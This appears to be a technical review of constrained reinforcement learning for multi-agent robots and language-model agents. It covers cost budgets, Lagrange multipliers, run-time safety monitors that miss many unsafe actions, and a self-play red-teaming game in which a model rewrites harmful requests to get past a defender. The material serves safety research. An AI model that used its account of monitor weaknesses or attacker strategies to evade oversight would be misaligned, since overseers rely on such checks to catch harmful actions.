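The average KL divergence can stay small even when the policy changes greatly in a rare state. Suppose one state accounts for a thousandth of the team's visits, and an update raises the probability of a dangerous action there from 0.1% to 99%. The KL divergence in that state is about 4.6 nats, but it adds only 0.0046 to the average, which is below the limit of 0.0065 used in the experiments on simulated walking and running robots.

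MACPO also approximates the reward and costs as linear functions of the network's parameters and the KL divergence as a quadratic one. It solves this simpler problem, then shortens the step until the constraints hold on the sampled data. It estimates advantages with critics trained on batches of episodes. If the resulting policy still appears to exceed a cost limit, a recovery step changes the parameters only to lower the cost.

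Recovery steps use up training data. According to Zhao, Yang and colleagues, in *Multi-Agent First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, MACPO's updates often become infeasible, and the recovery steps sometimes waste samples. Their alternative, MAFOCOPS, first calculates the ideal new policy for each agent without regard to what its network can represent:

π_new(a | s) ∝ π_old(a | s) exp( (A_R − ν A_C) / λ ).

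ν is the penalty weight on cost, and λ controls the size of the change. With the clean-up example's advantages, ν = 2 and λ = 1, a 50:50 choice becomes about 59:41 in favour of the targeted delete. MAFOCOPS then trains the network to imitate this policy, ignoring sampled states where the KL divergence is already above the limit. This is closer to the theory's per-state condition than an average limit is, but only for the sampled states. The paper refers to MACPO's analysis for its worst-case limit on violations.

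Gu and colleagues' other algorithm, MAPPO-Lagrangian, replaces the cost constraint with a penalty weighted by a multiplier, and the KL limit with PPO's clipping. The agents still update in turn, and within each turn the algorithm alternates between making a few improvements to the agent's policy and adjusting its multipliers. The penalty grows while an agent exceeds its cost limit, but the algorithm can still make an unsafe update. The paper's abstract states the per-iteration guarantee for both methods, but the theorem covers only Algorithm 1.

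The multiplier may also barely adjust during training. The paper lists a learning rate of 0.001 for it, but Zhang, So and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL*, report that the official code uses 0.0000001. At that rate, the multiplier stays close to its initial value, and the method is close to training with a fixed penalty, which the budget was supposed to replace.

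### The robot experiments

Gu and colleagues tested both algorithms on simulated robots whose joints they divided among several agents. In one version of the four-legged Ant, two agents control four joints each. The walking robots had to move along a corridor, and each step within 1.8 metres of a wall or after falling over incurred a cost of 1. A running robot called HalfCheetah had to keep its distance from moving bombs. In another task, two robot arms had to insert a peg into a hole without entering a forbidden zone.

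The budgets were 0.2 for Ant, 1 for a longer robot called ManyAgent Ant, 5 for HalfCheetah and 30 for the peg task. Ignoring discounting, a budget of 0.2 allows one unsafe step every five episodes of 1,000 steps each. The comparison included MAPPO, IPPO and HAPPO, three multi-agent algorithms that ignore costs. Each algorithm ran with five random seeds.

The two constrained methods, MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian, started with unsafe policies but soon brought their costs within the limits and kept them there. The three unconstrained methods broke the limits by a wide margin. MACPO's costs fell steadily, while MAPPO-Lagrangian sometimes corrected too little early in training. MAPPO-Lagrangian generally earned more reward than MACPO and beat the unconstrained MAPPO on the Ant tasks. No method earned more reward than HAPPO, one of the three that broke the limits.

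These results show that the practical algorithms can learn to respect budgets, but they do not test the theorem. Training began outside the feasible set. If the largest cost advantage were 1, an update with a KL divergence of 0.0065 would require a margin of about 257 for each agent, while the budgets on those tasks were 0.2 to 5. The costs also depended on the position of the robot's body after each step, which all its agents helped determine, so even this benchmark does not fit the assumption of separate costs. Small updates must have succeeded here for reasons other than the bound, such as smooth movements and frequent cost signals.

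Later comparisons have been less favourable to MACPO. In Patel and Truong's velocity tasks, it earned less than half the feasible return of MAPPO-Lagrangian. Zhang and colleagues left it out of their experiments because earlier work had found it similar to MAPPO-Lagrangian but much slower to train.

### Convergence with a Lagrange multiplier

Another kind of guarantee concerns where training ends up and allows violations along the way. It applies to primal-dual methods, which adjust the policy and the multiplier in alternation. For each value of the multiplier λ, the dual function gives the best score that any policy can reach with that penalty:

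g(λ) = max over π of [ J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d) ].

The lowest value of g is never below the best reward of a feasible policy. If the two are equal, strong duality holds, and finding the right multiplier solves the constrained problem.

In the disk example, where the agent can sweep or delete file by file on a budget of 0.05, this becomes

g(λ) = max(0.8 − 0.1λ, 0.6) + 0.05λ.

The dual function's lowest value is 0.70, at λ = 2. This equals the success rate of the policy that picks each method half the time, so strong duality holds. If the agent had to use the same method every time, the best feasible success rate would be 0.60, and the dual function's minimum would overestimate it by 0.10.

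Kushwaha and colleagues explain why duality holds for a single agent in a finite problem. They describe a policy by its occupancy measure, the discounted frequency with which it takes each action in each state. Expected reward and expected cost are both linear in these frequencies, and so are the rules that make the frequencies consistent with the environment. Finding the best feasible policy is therefore a linear program, for which strong duality is a standard result. Training a neural network does not search over occupancy measures directly, so it can still get stuck even if strong duality holds.

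The property can fail for teams. Suppose the coder and the runner must choose the same clean-up method, and the task fails harmlessly if they choose differently. If they could flip a shared coin, they could sweep together half the time and work carefully together the other half, completing the task in 70% of episodes at a cost of 0.05. But if each chooses independently, mixing the methods also produces mismatches. Their best option within budget is then to work carefully every time, which completes the task in 60% of episodes. The minimum of the dual function is still 0.70, which the two agents cannot achieve when they choose independently.

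In the same example, convergence can mean in practice that the multiplier hovers around 2, which makes the team alternate between sweeping, at twice the budget, and being careful. The average cost over many updates may be close to the budget even though about half of the policies exceed it.

The proofs for multi-agent methods are weaker than those for single agents. Li and Azizan describe two algorithms, one of them a decentralised policy-gradient method called Safe Dec-PG, that provably converge to a first-order stationary point. At such a point, the slopes of the reward and the costs indicate no small change that would help, but the policy may not be the best feasible one for the team.

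### Constraints at every state

Li and Azizan's main objection to all these methods is that they limit an average, when a single violation could be catastrophic. Their own framework requires a safety function h to be non-negative in every state the team visits. A state can meet this requirement even when a later violation is unavoidable. For example, a car speeding towards a wall five metres away has not hit anything yet, but no action can prevent the crash. The agents must therefore stay inside a smaller set of states from which they can remain safe indefinitely, known as a controlled invariant set.

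The algorithm finds such a set with a safety value function, which records the worst value of h along the future path, scaled by a discount. If the function is non-negative in a state, following the current safety policy from there will never cause a violation. Each agent has a safety policy trained only to raise this value and a task policy trained for reward. Inside the safe set, the task policy may choose only actions after which the safety policies could still keep the team safe. Outside it, the task policy copies the safety policy.

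As in MACPO, the agents update one at a time, so three agents with ten actions each compare 30 options per state instead of 1,000. Li and Azizan prove that the procedure converges to a generalised Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can improve the team's reward by changing only its own policy within the safe actions. Such an equilibrium can still be poor. For example, if two agents would finish sooner by both switching to a faster tool, but the task fails if only one switches, then both keeping the slow tool is an equilibrium.

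The proof assumes that each joint action leads to exactly one next state and that the algorithm can evaluate that state. The practical version, MADAC, has to estimate safety values with neural networks. When actions are continuous, it cannot list the safe ones, so it uses a Lagrange multiplier to favour them.

On six versions of three simulated robots, MADAC earned much more reward than MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian, with as few or fewer violations. MACPO did worst of the three, and even on HalfCheetah, the simplest robot, it did not learn to avoid violations completely. However, MACPO was built to meet a budget on average, and its settings came from tasks with different constraints. It also had the fewest violations early in training on HalfCheetah, when MAPPO-Lagrangian and, despite its convergence proof, MADAC quickly learned to run and broke the speed limit.

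Zhang and colleagues also want zero violations and explain why a Lagrange multiplier handles this badly. If the cost is never negative and the budget is zero, J_C − d is never negative, so the multiplier can rise but never fall. As it grows, the penalty's gradients grow too, and training becomes unstable. When they gave MAPPO-Lagrangian's multiplier a learning rate high enough to have an effect, its training curves fluctuated much more than those of their own method.

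Their method, Def-MARL, replaces the multiplier with a target z for the total task cost, such as time or distance. In their notation, h is positive when a constraint is broken. The problem becomes

minimise z subject to min over π of max{ h(π), J(π) − z } ≤ 0,

where h(π) is the worst constraint value during the episode and J(π) is the task cost. Suppose a short route costs 10 and has h = 1, while a long route costs 14 and has h = −0.5. With z = 12, the short route scores 1 and the long one 2, so neither qualifies. With z = 14, the long route scores 0 and is acceptable. The lowest achievable target is therefore 14, and the safe route wins. Because z is subtracted instead of multiplied, a large value does not inflate the gradients.

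During training, the agents learn policies for many values of z. When they act, each agent searches for the smallest z that its own safety critic accepts, and the team should use the largest of these values. Zhang and colleagues prove that this local search gives the same answer as a centralized search, provided that no two values of z lead to the same task cost. Like MADAC's proof, theirs assumes deterministic dynamics. It also assumes that the problem is solved exactly, while learned critics only approximate the exact solution.

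The experiments came close to zero violations but did not always reach it. On six navigation tasks with three agents, 97.9% to 99.0% of agents stayed safe throughout an episode, even though they did not share their values of z, which the theorem requires. A policy trained with eight agents kept 99.5% of agents safe in a group of 512. In a test with three real drones crossing a narrow corridor, all 16 runs succeeded, compared with 62.5% for a decentralised planning method and none for a centralised one, which often got stuck.

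Much of this safety came from an extra buffer that makes the agents reject targets their critics rate as only just safe. On a task where the agents form a line, 100% of them stayed safe with the largest buffer, compared with 93.4% without a buffer.

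## The view that constrained training carries over to language models

The first reason to think constrained training carries over to language models is that its objective needs only a way to count violations. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *GPAGENTBENCH-2K* that some jobs already call for such an objective. A doctor who fails to refer a high-risk patient can't make up for it with accurate diagnoses elsewhere, so an agent in that role should be as accurate as possible within fixed limits on such failures. If violations are only penalized in the reward, the policy can still commit them whenever the extra accuracy outweighs the penalty.

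In *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents*, Chua, Wang and Yao (2025) make the related claim that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way to train a chat model on people's preferences, teaches the model safety rules indirectly, through the answers people preferred. They expect a policy trained under explicit constraints to learn the rules directly, which would make it harder to exploit with adversarial prompts.

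The proofs for CPO and MACPO require small updates and a feasible starting policy. Fine-tuning already has something like small updates, because PPO and GRPO clip their updates and GRPO also penalises distance from a reference model. The robots in MACPO's experiments began with unsafe policies, but developers of a language model agent usually begin with a model that has had safety training. On this view, the model is close to feasible from the start, and further training only has to keep it there.

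### Safe RLHF

An early demonstration came from Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) in *Safe RLHF*. Their annotators compared pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and also marked each answer as harmful or not. The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness comparisons and a cost model on the harmlessness judgments. The cost model's score C is positive for a harmful answer and negative for a harmless one. PPO then maximised the average reward subject to

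E[C] + d ≤ 0,

where a larger d makes the limit stricter. The multiplier followed the rule

ln λ ← ln λ + α λ (E[C] + d),

with α a step size. Working with the logarithm keeps λ positive and makes it grow faster when it is already large. The training also used two critics, one for reward and one for cost, so it included a safety critic in the full sense.

Dai and colleagues applied three rounds of this training to Alpaca-7B, a small chat model. On their test prompts, the share of harmful answers fell from about 53% to about 2.5%, and evaluators also rated the answers more helpful. Training with fixed penalty weights gave a worse balance between helpfulness and harmlessness.

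However, the limit applied to the average score, not the number of violations. If nine answers have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of +8, the average is −0.1, so a batch with one very harmful answer can satisfy the constraint when d is zero. The experiment also covered only single replies to users, without tools or sequences of actions.

Later researchers kept the constraint but changed much of the rest of the method. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) cites versions for models that handle images and for robots that follow instructions. *Safe RLHF* needed six networks during training: the policy, its reference copy, the reward and cost models, and the two critics. GRPO removes the critics, and a program that checks outputs can replace the learned reward and cost models. But most GRPO methods with several goals went back to hand-set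 weights. In one, the developers scored answers for politeness, meaningfulness, actionability and safety, then added the four scores.

### Budgets for GRPO

Constrained GRPO brings the multiplier back. Each cost is 1 if an output breaks a rule and 0 otherwise, so a developer can set the budget as a rate, such as 1% of outputs. Girgis and colleagues calculate the multipliers with a softmax,

λ_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_R) + Σ exp(z_j)),

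where the sum runs over all the constraints. This makes the weights on the reward and the costs add up to 1, with λ_R the share left for the reward. While constraint k is over budget, training raises z_k, which increases the weight on that cost and reduces all the others.

The obvious way to use the weights is to combine each output's reward and costs into one score,

S = λ_R R − Σ λ_k C_k,

and then standardise that score within the group, as GRPO usually does. Girgis and colleagues prove that this distorts the multipliers. Once each component has been put on a common scale, with a standard deviation of 1, the weight on cost k is no longer λ_k but

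λ_k σ_k / σ_S,

where σ_k is the standard deviation of that cost within the group and σ_S is that of the combined score. The actual weight therefore depends on which outputs the group happens to contain.

In extreme cases, dividing by the standard deviation can cancel the effect of the weight on the cost. Suppose the runner in the workspace attempts a task eight times, completes it every time and once deletes a file it shouldn't. With a weight of 0.01, the seven runs without the violation score 0.99 and the other scores 0.98. Despite this small gap, dividing by the standard deviation gives the violating run an advantage of −2.65 and the others +0.38. A weight of 0.50 would give exactly the same advantages.

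Now suppose no run deletes anything, four of the eight complete the task, and the weight on the cost has risen to 0.99, leaving 0.01 for the reward. Successful runs score 0.01 and failed ones 0. Standardisation turns these scores into advantages of +1 and −1, so the update reinforces task completion as strongly as it would if the reward had full weight.

The remedy is to standardise each component first and combine them afterwards:

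A_i = λ_R (R_i − mean R) / σ_R − Σ λ_k (C_k,i − mean C_k) / σ_k.

A component that is the same for every output contributes nothing. The violating run in the first group now gets −0.026, and a successful run in the second gets +0.01. Once again, raising a multiplier increases the pressure to avoid violations.

As Girgis and colleagues acknowledge, this means the update no longer follows the original Lagrangian exactly. Dividing a rare cost by its small standard deviation increases its influence, so λ is no longer a fixed exchange rate between reward and violations, as it was in the disk example. The multiplier still responds to the true violation rate, so if it settles, the policy is on its budget, but another policy within the same budget might earn more reward. The paper's theorems cover only how the update responds to the multipliers and do not bound the cost of any policy that training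 produces.

### From lava to word problems

The first test used a 10 × 10 grid with lava on 20% of the squares. An agent had to reach a goal without stepping on lava or letting its battery fall below 10%, and the budget for each type of violation was 1%. When the researchers standardised the scores separately, the violation rates rose towards the budget and training was more consistent across five random seeds. When they combined the scores before standardising them, both rates fell close to zero early on and stayed there, although the multipliers were small.

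The agent committed almost no violations, but this made it reach the goal less reliably, and it was more cautious than it had been asked to be. In a separate test with fixed weights, a lava weight of only 0.01 brought lava visits close to their minimum when scores were combined before standardisation. This is because standardisation can make even a tiny penalty count as much as a large one, as in the group of eight successful runs with one violation.

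The driving experiment used a 3-billion-parameter language model that also takes images as input and writes a planned four-second trajectory as text. Girgis and colleagues rewarded progress and comfort and set limits of 1% on at-fault collisions, leaving the drivable area and driving in the wrong direction. The benchmark score runs from 0 to 1 and is 0 for any scene with a serious violation.

On ordinary test scenes, the model scored 0.651 before reinforcement learning and 0.774 after Constrained GRPO. Combining the scores before standardising them gave 0.743. GRPO with fixed, equal weights scored 0.445 or 0.490, depending on the order of standardisation, which was worse than no reinforcement learning. Hand-tuned weights reached at most 0.623. These results are good evidence that a budget can be easier to use than a set of weights. When the scores were combined first, the model kept increasing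 its progress after the weight on progress had fallen almost to zero, which is the distortion in the second group of eight.

But the trained model did not stay within its limits on the test scenes. It left the drivable area in 7.2% of ordinary scenes and in 17% of scenes that started from a bad position or heading, though the limit was 1%.

For mathematics, the researchers trained models of three sizes on school word problems. The reward favoured short answers, and the constraints required answers to be correct, properly formatted and whole numbers. A wrong answer counted as a constraint violation, although the experiment had nothing to do with harm. The largest model, with 7 billion parameters, got 88.7% of test problems right, compared with 73.1% when scores were combined first. Its target was 95%. All three models met their targets on the training problems but fell short on new ones. A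 multiplier controls the violation rate on the training prompts, and these results show how much that rate can change on other prompts.

### What the missing critic would have known

Constrained GRPO carries the constraint and its multiplier over to language models, but it has no critic, including a safety critic.

Its absence matters most when violations are rare. At a violation rate of 1%, a group of 8 outputs contains no violation with probability 0.99⁸, or about 92%. Every cost in such a group is zero, so the group gives the policy no cost signal. With groups of 16, the size in the driving experiment, the probability of no violation is 85%. A developer would need about 300 outputs per prompt for a 95% chance of at least one violation.

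Even a group with a violation gives limited information. The seven clean outputs all get the same small credit, although some may have run the same dangerous command and avoided a violation by luck. A critic that had learned the command's 0.30 risk could discourage it in every output that used it. The multiplier's signal is also noisy. If a batch contains 64 outputs and the true violation rate is exactly 1%, about 53% of batches show no violations and push the multiplier down, while a single violation gives a measured rate of 1.6% and pushes it up.

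Girgis and colleagues compared their method with PPO-Lagrangian, which has a critic. In the driving task, the critic was a second copy of the 3-billion-parameter model with a separate output for each reward and cost. PPO-Lagrangian had fewer at-fault collisions on ordinary scenes, 1.4% against 4.3%, and a higher overall score on the harder scenes, 0.536 against 0.516. It also made less progress along the route, so some of the difference may come from more cautious driving. In mathematics, it did much worse with the two smaller models and slightly better with the largest. A critic for text is evidently possible, but it makes training take more computation, and these experiments don't show whether it would predict a rare deletion.

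### Referrals, danger cells and API bills

Three other projects come closer to agents that act over several steps. Their costs measure very different things.

Chen and colleagues built a simulated general practice from 2,428 real cases. An agent can question and examine the patient, order tests, diagnose, treat or refer to a specialist. Hand-written rules determine which of these actions it may take at each stage. The safety cost is 1 if the agent treats a patient who needed a referral or refers one who could have been treated locally. A second cost records spending on tests, with a budget of $100 per consultation.

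Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model with Constrained GRPO. Before training, the model missed 89.6% of the required referrals. Ordinary GRPO reduced this to 83.6% and Constrained GRPO to 82.1%, a difference of three patients among the 201 referral cases in the test set. Average spending on tests was $435, more than four times the budget. They say that the method gives no formal safety guarantee and that the results are far from clinically acceptable.

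Two design choices help explain the weak result. First, the safety budget was zero, so the multiplier could rise but never fall, the problem that Zhang and colleagues identified for zero-violation constraints in robotics. Chen and colleagues capped the multiplier at 6 to keep training stable, and once it reaches the cap, it acts as a fixed penalty. Second, the cost function treats both kinds of error as equally bad. By this measure, an agent that never referred anyone would be safer than the trained agent, because it would be wrong in 41% of the test cases (201 of 485) rather than 49%.

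Chua and colleagues used a much simpler task, a 5 × 5 grid described in sentences, with commands such as "go north". The cost of a move was its probability of entering a danger cell, learned from examples of good and bad routes. Their framework includes adjustable multipliers and a trust region, but the experiment used a fixed penalty weight of 0.5. The paper contains no proofs about constraint violations.

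A simple agent that stored a value for every square averaged 0.83 violations per episode with the learned cost and 1.76 without it. After the researchers added a second danger cell, the averages were 1.52 and 2.59. DistilBERT, a small language model, had no violations when fine-tuned with the learned cost, but it reached the goal only 20% of the time. With a hand-written cost, the same model reached the goal 90% of the time and averaged 0.08 violations. An agent that rarely reaches the goal can easily avoid danger, so zero violations are weak evidence that the learned constraint works.

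The closest use of Constrained Policy Optimization itself aims to save money rather than improve safety. In *Conformal Constrained Policy Optimization for Cost-Effective LLM Agents*, Si, Jang and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to manage two language models, one cheap and one expensive. In each round, the network accepts either model's answer or starts another round, up to four in total. It is trained to minimise spending under a coverage constraint, which requires the final set of answers to include the correct one in at least 90% of questions, unless neither model ever produced it.

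This method's guarantee comes from conformal prediction, not from constrained training. Conformal prediction uses held-out examples to choose a threshold. Here, the system keeps every action whose probability is above the threshold, and the researchers lower the threshold until the sets of kept actions contain the right answer often enough. The guarantee applies only if new questions resemble the held-out ones.

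On one question-answering benchmark, ordinary Constrained Policy Optimization reached 83.2% coverage, short of its 90% target. The full method, which adds calibration, reached 90.2% for 6.6 cents over the whole test set, with an average of 2.35 answers per set. Ordinary training followed by the same calibration reached 90.5% for 7.8 cents. Si and colleagues therefore showed that constrained training can save money once calibration provides the reliability. Their guarantee would be hard to extend to the workspace. A system can return two answers and let the user choose, but when a runner executes two commands, both take effect. The network also chose among only three actions, which avoids the difficulty of open-ended text.

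### Does safety training last?

Training a safe model to be more helpful might undo its safety. Earlier studies of chat models found that this happens easily, sometimes even with harmless training data. Plaut (2026) got a more encouraging result with tool-using agents in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*.

The tests came from ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which one language model acts as the agent, a second simulates the tools and a third scores the outcome. Most of the requests are legitimate but risky. In one, a user with a nearly full disk asks the agent to delete files, and the agent has to work out that it shouldn't delete anything important. Plaut collected 3,888 attempts from 27 models and scored each for safety and helpfulness on a scale from 0 to 3. He then fine-tuned four models by direct preference optimization, which trains a model to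 favour the better of two outputs without a separate reward model. He used half of the tasks for training and half for testing, and scored the final models with a different evaluator from the one that had supplied their training data.

His measure of persistence is

(safety after both stages − safety after helpfulness training alone) / (safety after safety training alone − safety after helpfulness training alone).

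If these three scores were 2.26, 1.00 and 2.50, persistence would be 1.26 / 1.50, or 84%. Plaut reports that 84% of the safety gains remained after the later helpfulness training.

This supports the idea that a safe starting point can last, at least under favourable conditions like these, where the second stage penalised distance from the safety-trained model. But that stage had no cost budget, and keeping 84% of the safety gain may not be enough to meet one. Suppose the workspace agents average 0.50 violations per episode after helpfulness training alone, and safety training reduces this to 0.05. If 84% of that improvement survives, the rate rises to 0.12, more than twice the budget.

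The same study also gives reason to doubt that safety-trained models start out feasible. All 19 open-weight models that Plaut tested scored poorly on safety, including the four he later trained, which already had safety training from their developers. The models usually acted at the first opportunity instead of gathering information. A model that has learned to refuse harmful requests can still be far from feasible when a harmless request requires care.

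Plaut also found that safer models were consistently less helpful. A linear relationship between safety and helpfulness explained 77% of the variation between training methods, and training for both goals at once produced a model on the same line. The training data did include attempts that did well on both, for example by looking up the relevant facts and then offering the user a choice. A budget could help a developer choose a point on that line, but no method in these experiments avoided the trade-off.

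### When reward and safety are independent

Another argument relies on the KL penalty. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) studies training with verifiable rewards, where an answer earns 1 if a program confirms it is correct and 0 otherwise. Training maximises this reward minus the penalty, which is β times the KL divergence from the original model.

They treat writing an answer as choosing one of a finite number of paths r, each with a fixed probability of success g(r) and a fixed probability of being safe s(r). The best policy then reweights the original one:

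p_new(r) ∝ p_old(r) exp(g(r) / β).

If w(r) stands for exp(g(r) / β), the change in the safety rate is at most

|Cov(s, w)| / E[w],

with the covariance and the average taken over the original model's paths. The two quantities are in fact equal, as the formula for the best policy shows. If success and safety are statistically independent, the covariance is zero and training leaves safety unchanged. When they aren't independent, Cho and colleagues give a worst-case bound,

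√χ², where χ² = E[(p_new / p_old − 1)²].

Independence is plausible when the reward is unrelated to the danger. Cho and colleagues trained models on mathematics and tested them, along with existing models trained on mathematics or code, on about 1,400 harmful prompts. They report that reasoning improved while safety stayed the same or improved. The theorem doesn't fully explain this result, because training computes the reward and the KL penalty only on the training prompts. The formula for the best policy therefore doesn't determine the model's behaviour on other prompts.

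In the workspace, independence fails because the same command determines both success and safety. In the earlier clean-up example, the sweeping delete earns 0.20 more reward than the targeted one but carries 0.28 more risk, and a policy that picks each command half the time fails with probability 0.16. With β = 0.1, the best policy under the KL penalty picks the sweeping delete 88% of the time, which raises the failure probability to 0.27. The worst-case bound allows a change of 0.76, which is too loose to be useful. With β = 0.02, the policy would pick the sweeping delete almost every time.

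If training subtracts a cost term equal to twice the risk from the reward, and β is still 0.1, the best policy picks the sweep less than 3% of the time. The failure probability falls to about 0.03, within the budget of 0.05. With the KL penalty alone, the risk grew. The calculation assumes that training reaches the best policy and that the cost of each command is accurate, which a learned cost may not be.

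## The view that the guarantee must come from filters or adversarial games

A policy that meets its budget in training can exceed it on new tasks, as the driving model trained with Constrained GRPO did. Some researchers therefore look for a guarantee instead in a filter that checks each action at run time or in a game against an attacker.

### A filter that looks ahead

Many developers use guardrails, filters that classify a language model's inputs or outputs and block those that look harmful. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Refusal to Recovery* that this isn't enough for agents. The harm an agent does depends on what its action leads to, which the wording of its output may not reveal. Blocking an action can also be dangerous. If a model is steering a car towards an obstacle and the guardrail only blocks its commands, the car crashes.

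Their guardrail starts from a failure set, the states that must never occur. The designers also supply a margin, ℓ(s), which measures how far a state is from failure and is negative inside the failure set. For a shopping agent, the margin might be the user's budget minus the total in the cart.

As in Li and Azizan's method for robot teams, the next component is a safety value function,

V(z) = max over π of [ min over t of ℓ(s_t) ],

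where z is the agent's record of what it has observed and done so far. V is the smallest margin the agent will ever reach if it does all it can to avoid failure. A negative value means that failure is no longer avoidable.

A monitor then tests each proposed action by calculating

Q(z, a) = min{ ℓ(s′), V(z′) },

with s′ and z′ the state and the record after the action. If Q is positive, the agent carries out its action. If not, a recovery policy replaces it with the action that has the highest Q, much as the recovery policy in *Recovery RL* took over from a robot's task policy.

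Suppose a shopping agent has a budget of $50, and its cart contains items costing $40, $30, $25 and $15. It can remove two of them before checkout, and only the total at checkout counts. Removing the two most expensive items leaves $40, a margin of $10. If the agent proposes to remove the $15 item first, the lowest total it can then reach is $55, by removing the $40 item. The monitor therefore gives the proposal a value of −5, and the recovery policy removes the $40 item instead. A filter that looked only one step ahead would approve the proposal, because it lowers the total from $110 to $95.

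Pandya and colleagues trained the monitor and the recovery policy together by fine-tuning a 1-billion-parameter language model on the outcomes of simulated episodes. They treated each token as an action, but the margin changes only when the complete action takes effect. To keep the model from producing gibberish, they let it choose only among the tokens that the original model rated most likely, up to a combined probability of 90%. They avoided the usual KL penalty because it could have kept the model from learning the correct sign of Q, which the monitor depends on. The finished guardrail doesn't need access to the weights of the agent it protects.

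### Driving, shopping and advice

In the driving test, a simulated car had to pass two obstacles without leaving the road. The model read a text description of the scene and chose to steer left, steer right or go straight. With the recovery policy in control throughout, the car reached its goal safely in 77.3% of runs and crashed or left the road in 18.8%. For a version that received the car's exact position instead of text, the figures were 85.2% and 13.2%. GPT-5, set to minimal reasoning and prompted for the same task without extra training, reached the goal in 39.5% of runs.

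Results depended heavily on the source of the safety signal. For comparison, the researchers trained other recovery policies on ratings of single actions. The success rate was 44.4% when another language model supplied the ratings and 81.9% when they came from the exact-position version. The latter is higher than the guardrail's own result, but developers will rarely have such accurate ratings.

The monitor approved 99% of safe actions, meaning those from which the recovery policy could still save the car, but it flagged only 56% of unsafe ones.

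Pandya and colleagues then used the same guardrail to protect three language models of different sizes, and it gave the highest success rate with each. For comparison, they retrained Llama Guard, a widely used safety classifier, to predict whether the next step would cause a failure. This version had the fewest failures, but only because it ended the simulation when it detected danger, which isn't an option for a moving car. Adding a recovery policy barely raised its success rate, because its warnings came too late for the car to recover.

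The shopping test had eight starting carts, and the agent had to get each total below $50 by removing at most five items. The guardrail model succeeded with seven carts, as did GPT-4o without special training, while the model the guardrail was built from succeeded with five. With so few carts, a difference of two is weak evidence that the guardrail model is better than the one it was built from.

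In the last test, the guardrail model advised a simulated driver, played by another language model. The researchers put the correct steering action into the adviser's prompt, so the test measured whether the adviser could persuade the driver, not whether it could find the safe action. When the adviser spoke only if the monitor flagged the driver's intended action, the failure rate fell from 54.7% to 25.4%. With a driver that listened only to urgent advice, the failure rate fell from 67.8% to 57.1%.

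### What the control theory promises

If the value function is exact, an agent that starts in a safe state always has at least one action that keeps it safe. The monitor blocks any action that would make it unsafe, so failure never occurs. This guarantee requires a failure set that covers every harm that matters, a record with enough information about the world to calculate the margin, and an available recovery action. If the runner has already started a script that permanently deletes files, the next command may be too late to save them.

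Pandya and colleagues average V over the possible next states, which causes a further problem when an action's consequences are uncertain. If an action leads to a value of +1 with probability 0.9 and −5 with probability 0.1, the average is 0.4, so the monitor approves the action even though one time in ten the agent can no longer avoid failure. The driving simulation had no such randomness, but where there is some, a strict guarantee needs the worst case instead of the average.

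When a network has to learn the value function, the guarantee no longer holds exactly, and safety depends on how often the network is wrong. If the workspace agents would attempt 0.50 violations per episode, a monitor that catches 56% of them leaves 0.22, more than four times the budget of 0.05, even if every replacement action is harmless. To meet the budget, the monitor would have to catch at least 90%.

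Opponents of this approach can therefore object that it only moves the problem to run time, because a safety critic that misses a dangerous command during training will also miss it then. Supporters can reply that a filter has a narrower task, because it needs only the correct sign of Q for the action at hand, and that developers can test and replace it without retraining the agent. The results with three different agents support the second point. But Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a simulator with reliable safety outcomes, which many tasks lack, and that each guardrail works for one fixed definition of failure. A disposable copy of the workspace could supply such outcomes for file deletions, but not for every harm that software can cause.

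### A budget inside the state

In *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) make a stronger claim for run-time control. Their method, InferenceGuard, leaves the model's weights unchanged and searches for a safe response as the model generates text. In mathematics, "almost surely" means with probability 1.

The idea is to add the remaining budget z to the state. It starts at d, and after a cost c it becomes

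z′ = (z − c) / γ.

If the budget runs out, the task cost becomes infinite, so a policy with any chance of exhausting the budget has an infinite expected cost. A policy with a finite expected cost therefore stays within budget with probability 1.

This limit applies to every episode, not to an average. In the disk example, a single destructive episode would exceed the budget, so the agent must always delete files one at a time, and its success rate falls from 70% to 60%.

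The theorem assumes that costs are never negative, since a negative cost would add to the remaining budget. It also assumes that a policy with finite cost exists and that the model follows the best one. Like MACPO's theorem, it limits measured cost, not harm itself.

In practice, Ji and colleagues replace the infinite penalty with a large number n, so a large enough reward can outweigh it. If an action adds 0.2 to the expected reward and exceeds the budget once in 10,000 attempts, n must be at least about 2,000 to rule it out. They also train a small critic on the model's internal activations to predict whether the budget will last until the end of the response and how good the response will be. The search samples several continuations at a time and keeps the best. A continuation avoids the penalty if the critic predicts a chance above 50% of staying within budget, so the search can keep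 one that has a substantial predicted chance of exceeding it. Complete responses are checked directly against the budget, but this helps only if the search has found a safe one.

InferenceGuard kept 91.04% of responses within budget with Alpaca-7B and 100% with Beaver-7B-v3, which already had safety training. These were the highest rates in a comparison that included searches with a Lagrangian penalty. Still, about 9% of Alpaca's responses exceeded a limit that the theorem's ideal policy would never exceed. Ji and colleagues left deliberate attacks to future work and tested only text. The search can discard a bad sentence before anyone reads it, but it can't see what follows a command without running the command or simulating the result.

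### A game against an attacker

In the second view, the guarantee comes from game theory. Developers usually collect attacks on a fixed model and then train the model to resist them, so the defence is always behind. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes Self-RedTeam, a method that trains attacker and defender at the same time. The same language model plays both roles. As the attacker, it rewrites a harmful or harmless request to make it harder to judge, and as the defender, it replies. The model reasons privately before writing in each role, and a classifier labels whether the request is harmful, whether the reply is harmful and whether the reply is a refusal.

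The defender gains h points for a harmless reply and loses h for a harmful one. It also gains r points for refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one, and loses r otherwise. The r points discourage the defender from refusing everything. The attacker's score is the negative of the defender's, so this part of the game is zero-sum. With h = 2 and r = 1, refusing scores +3 if the request is harmful and +1 if it is harmless, while a helpful, harmless answer to a harmless request scores +3. A harmful answer scores −3 if the request is harmful and −1 if it is harmless.

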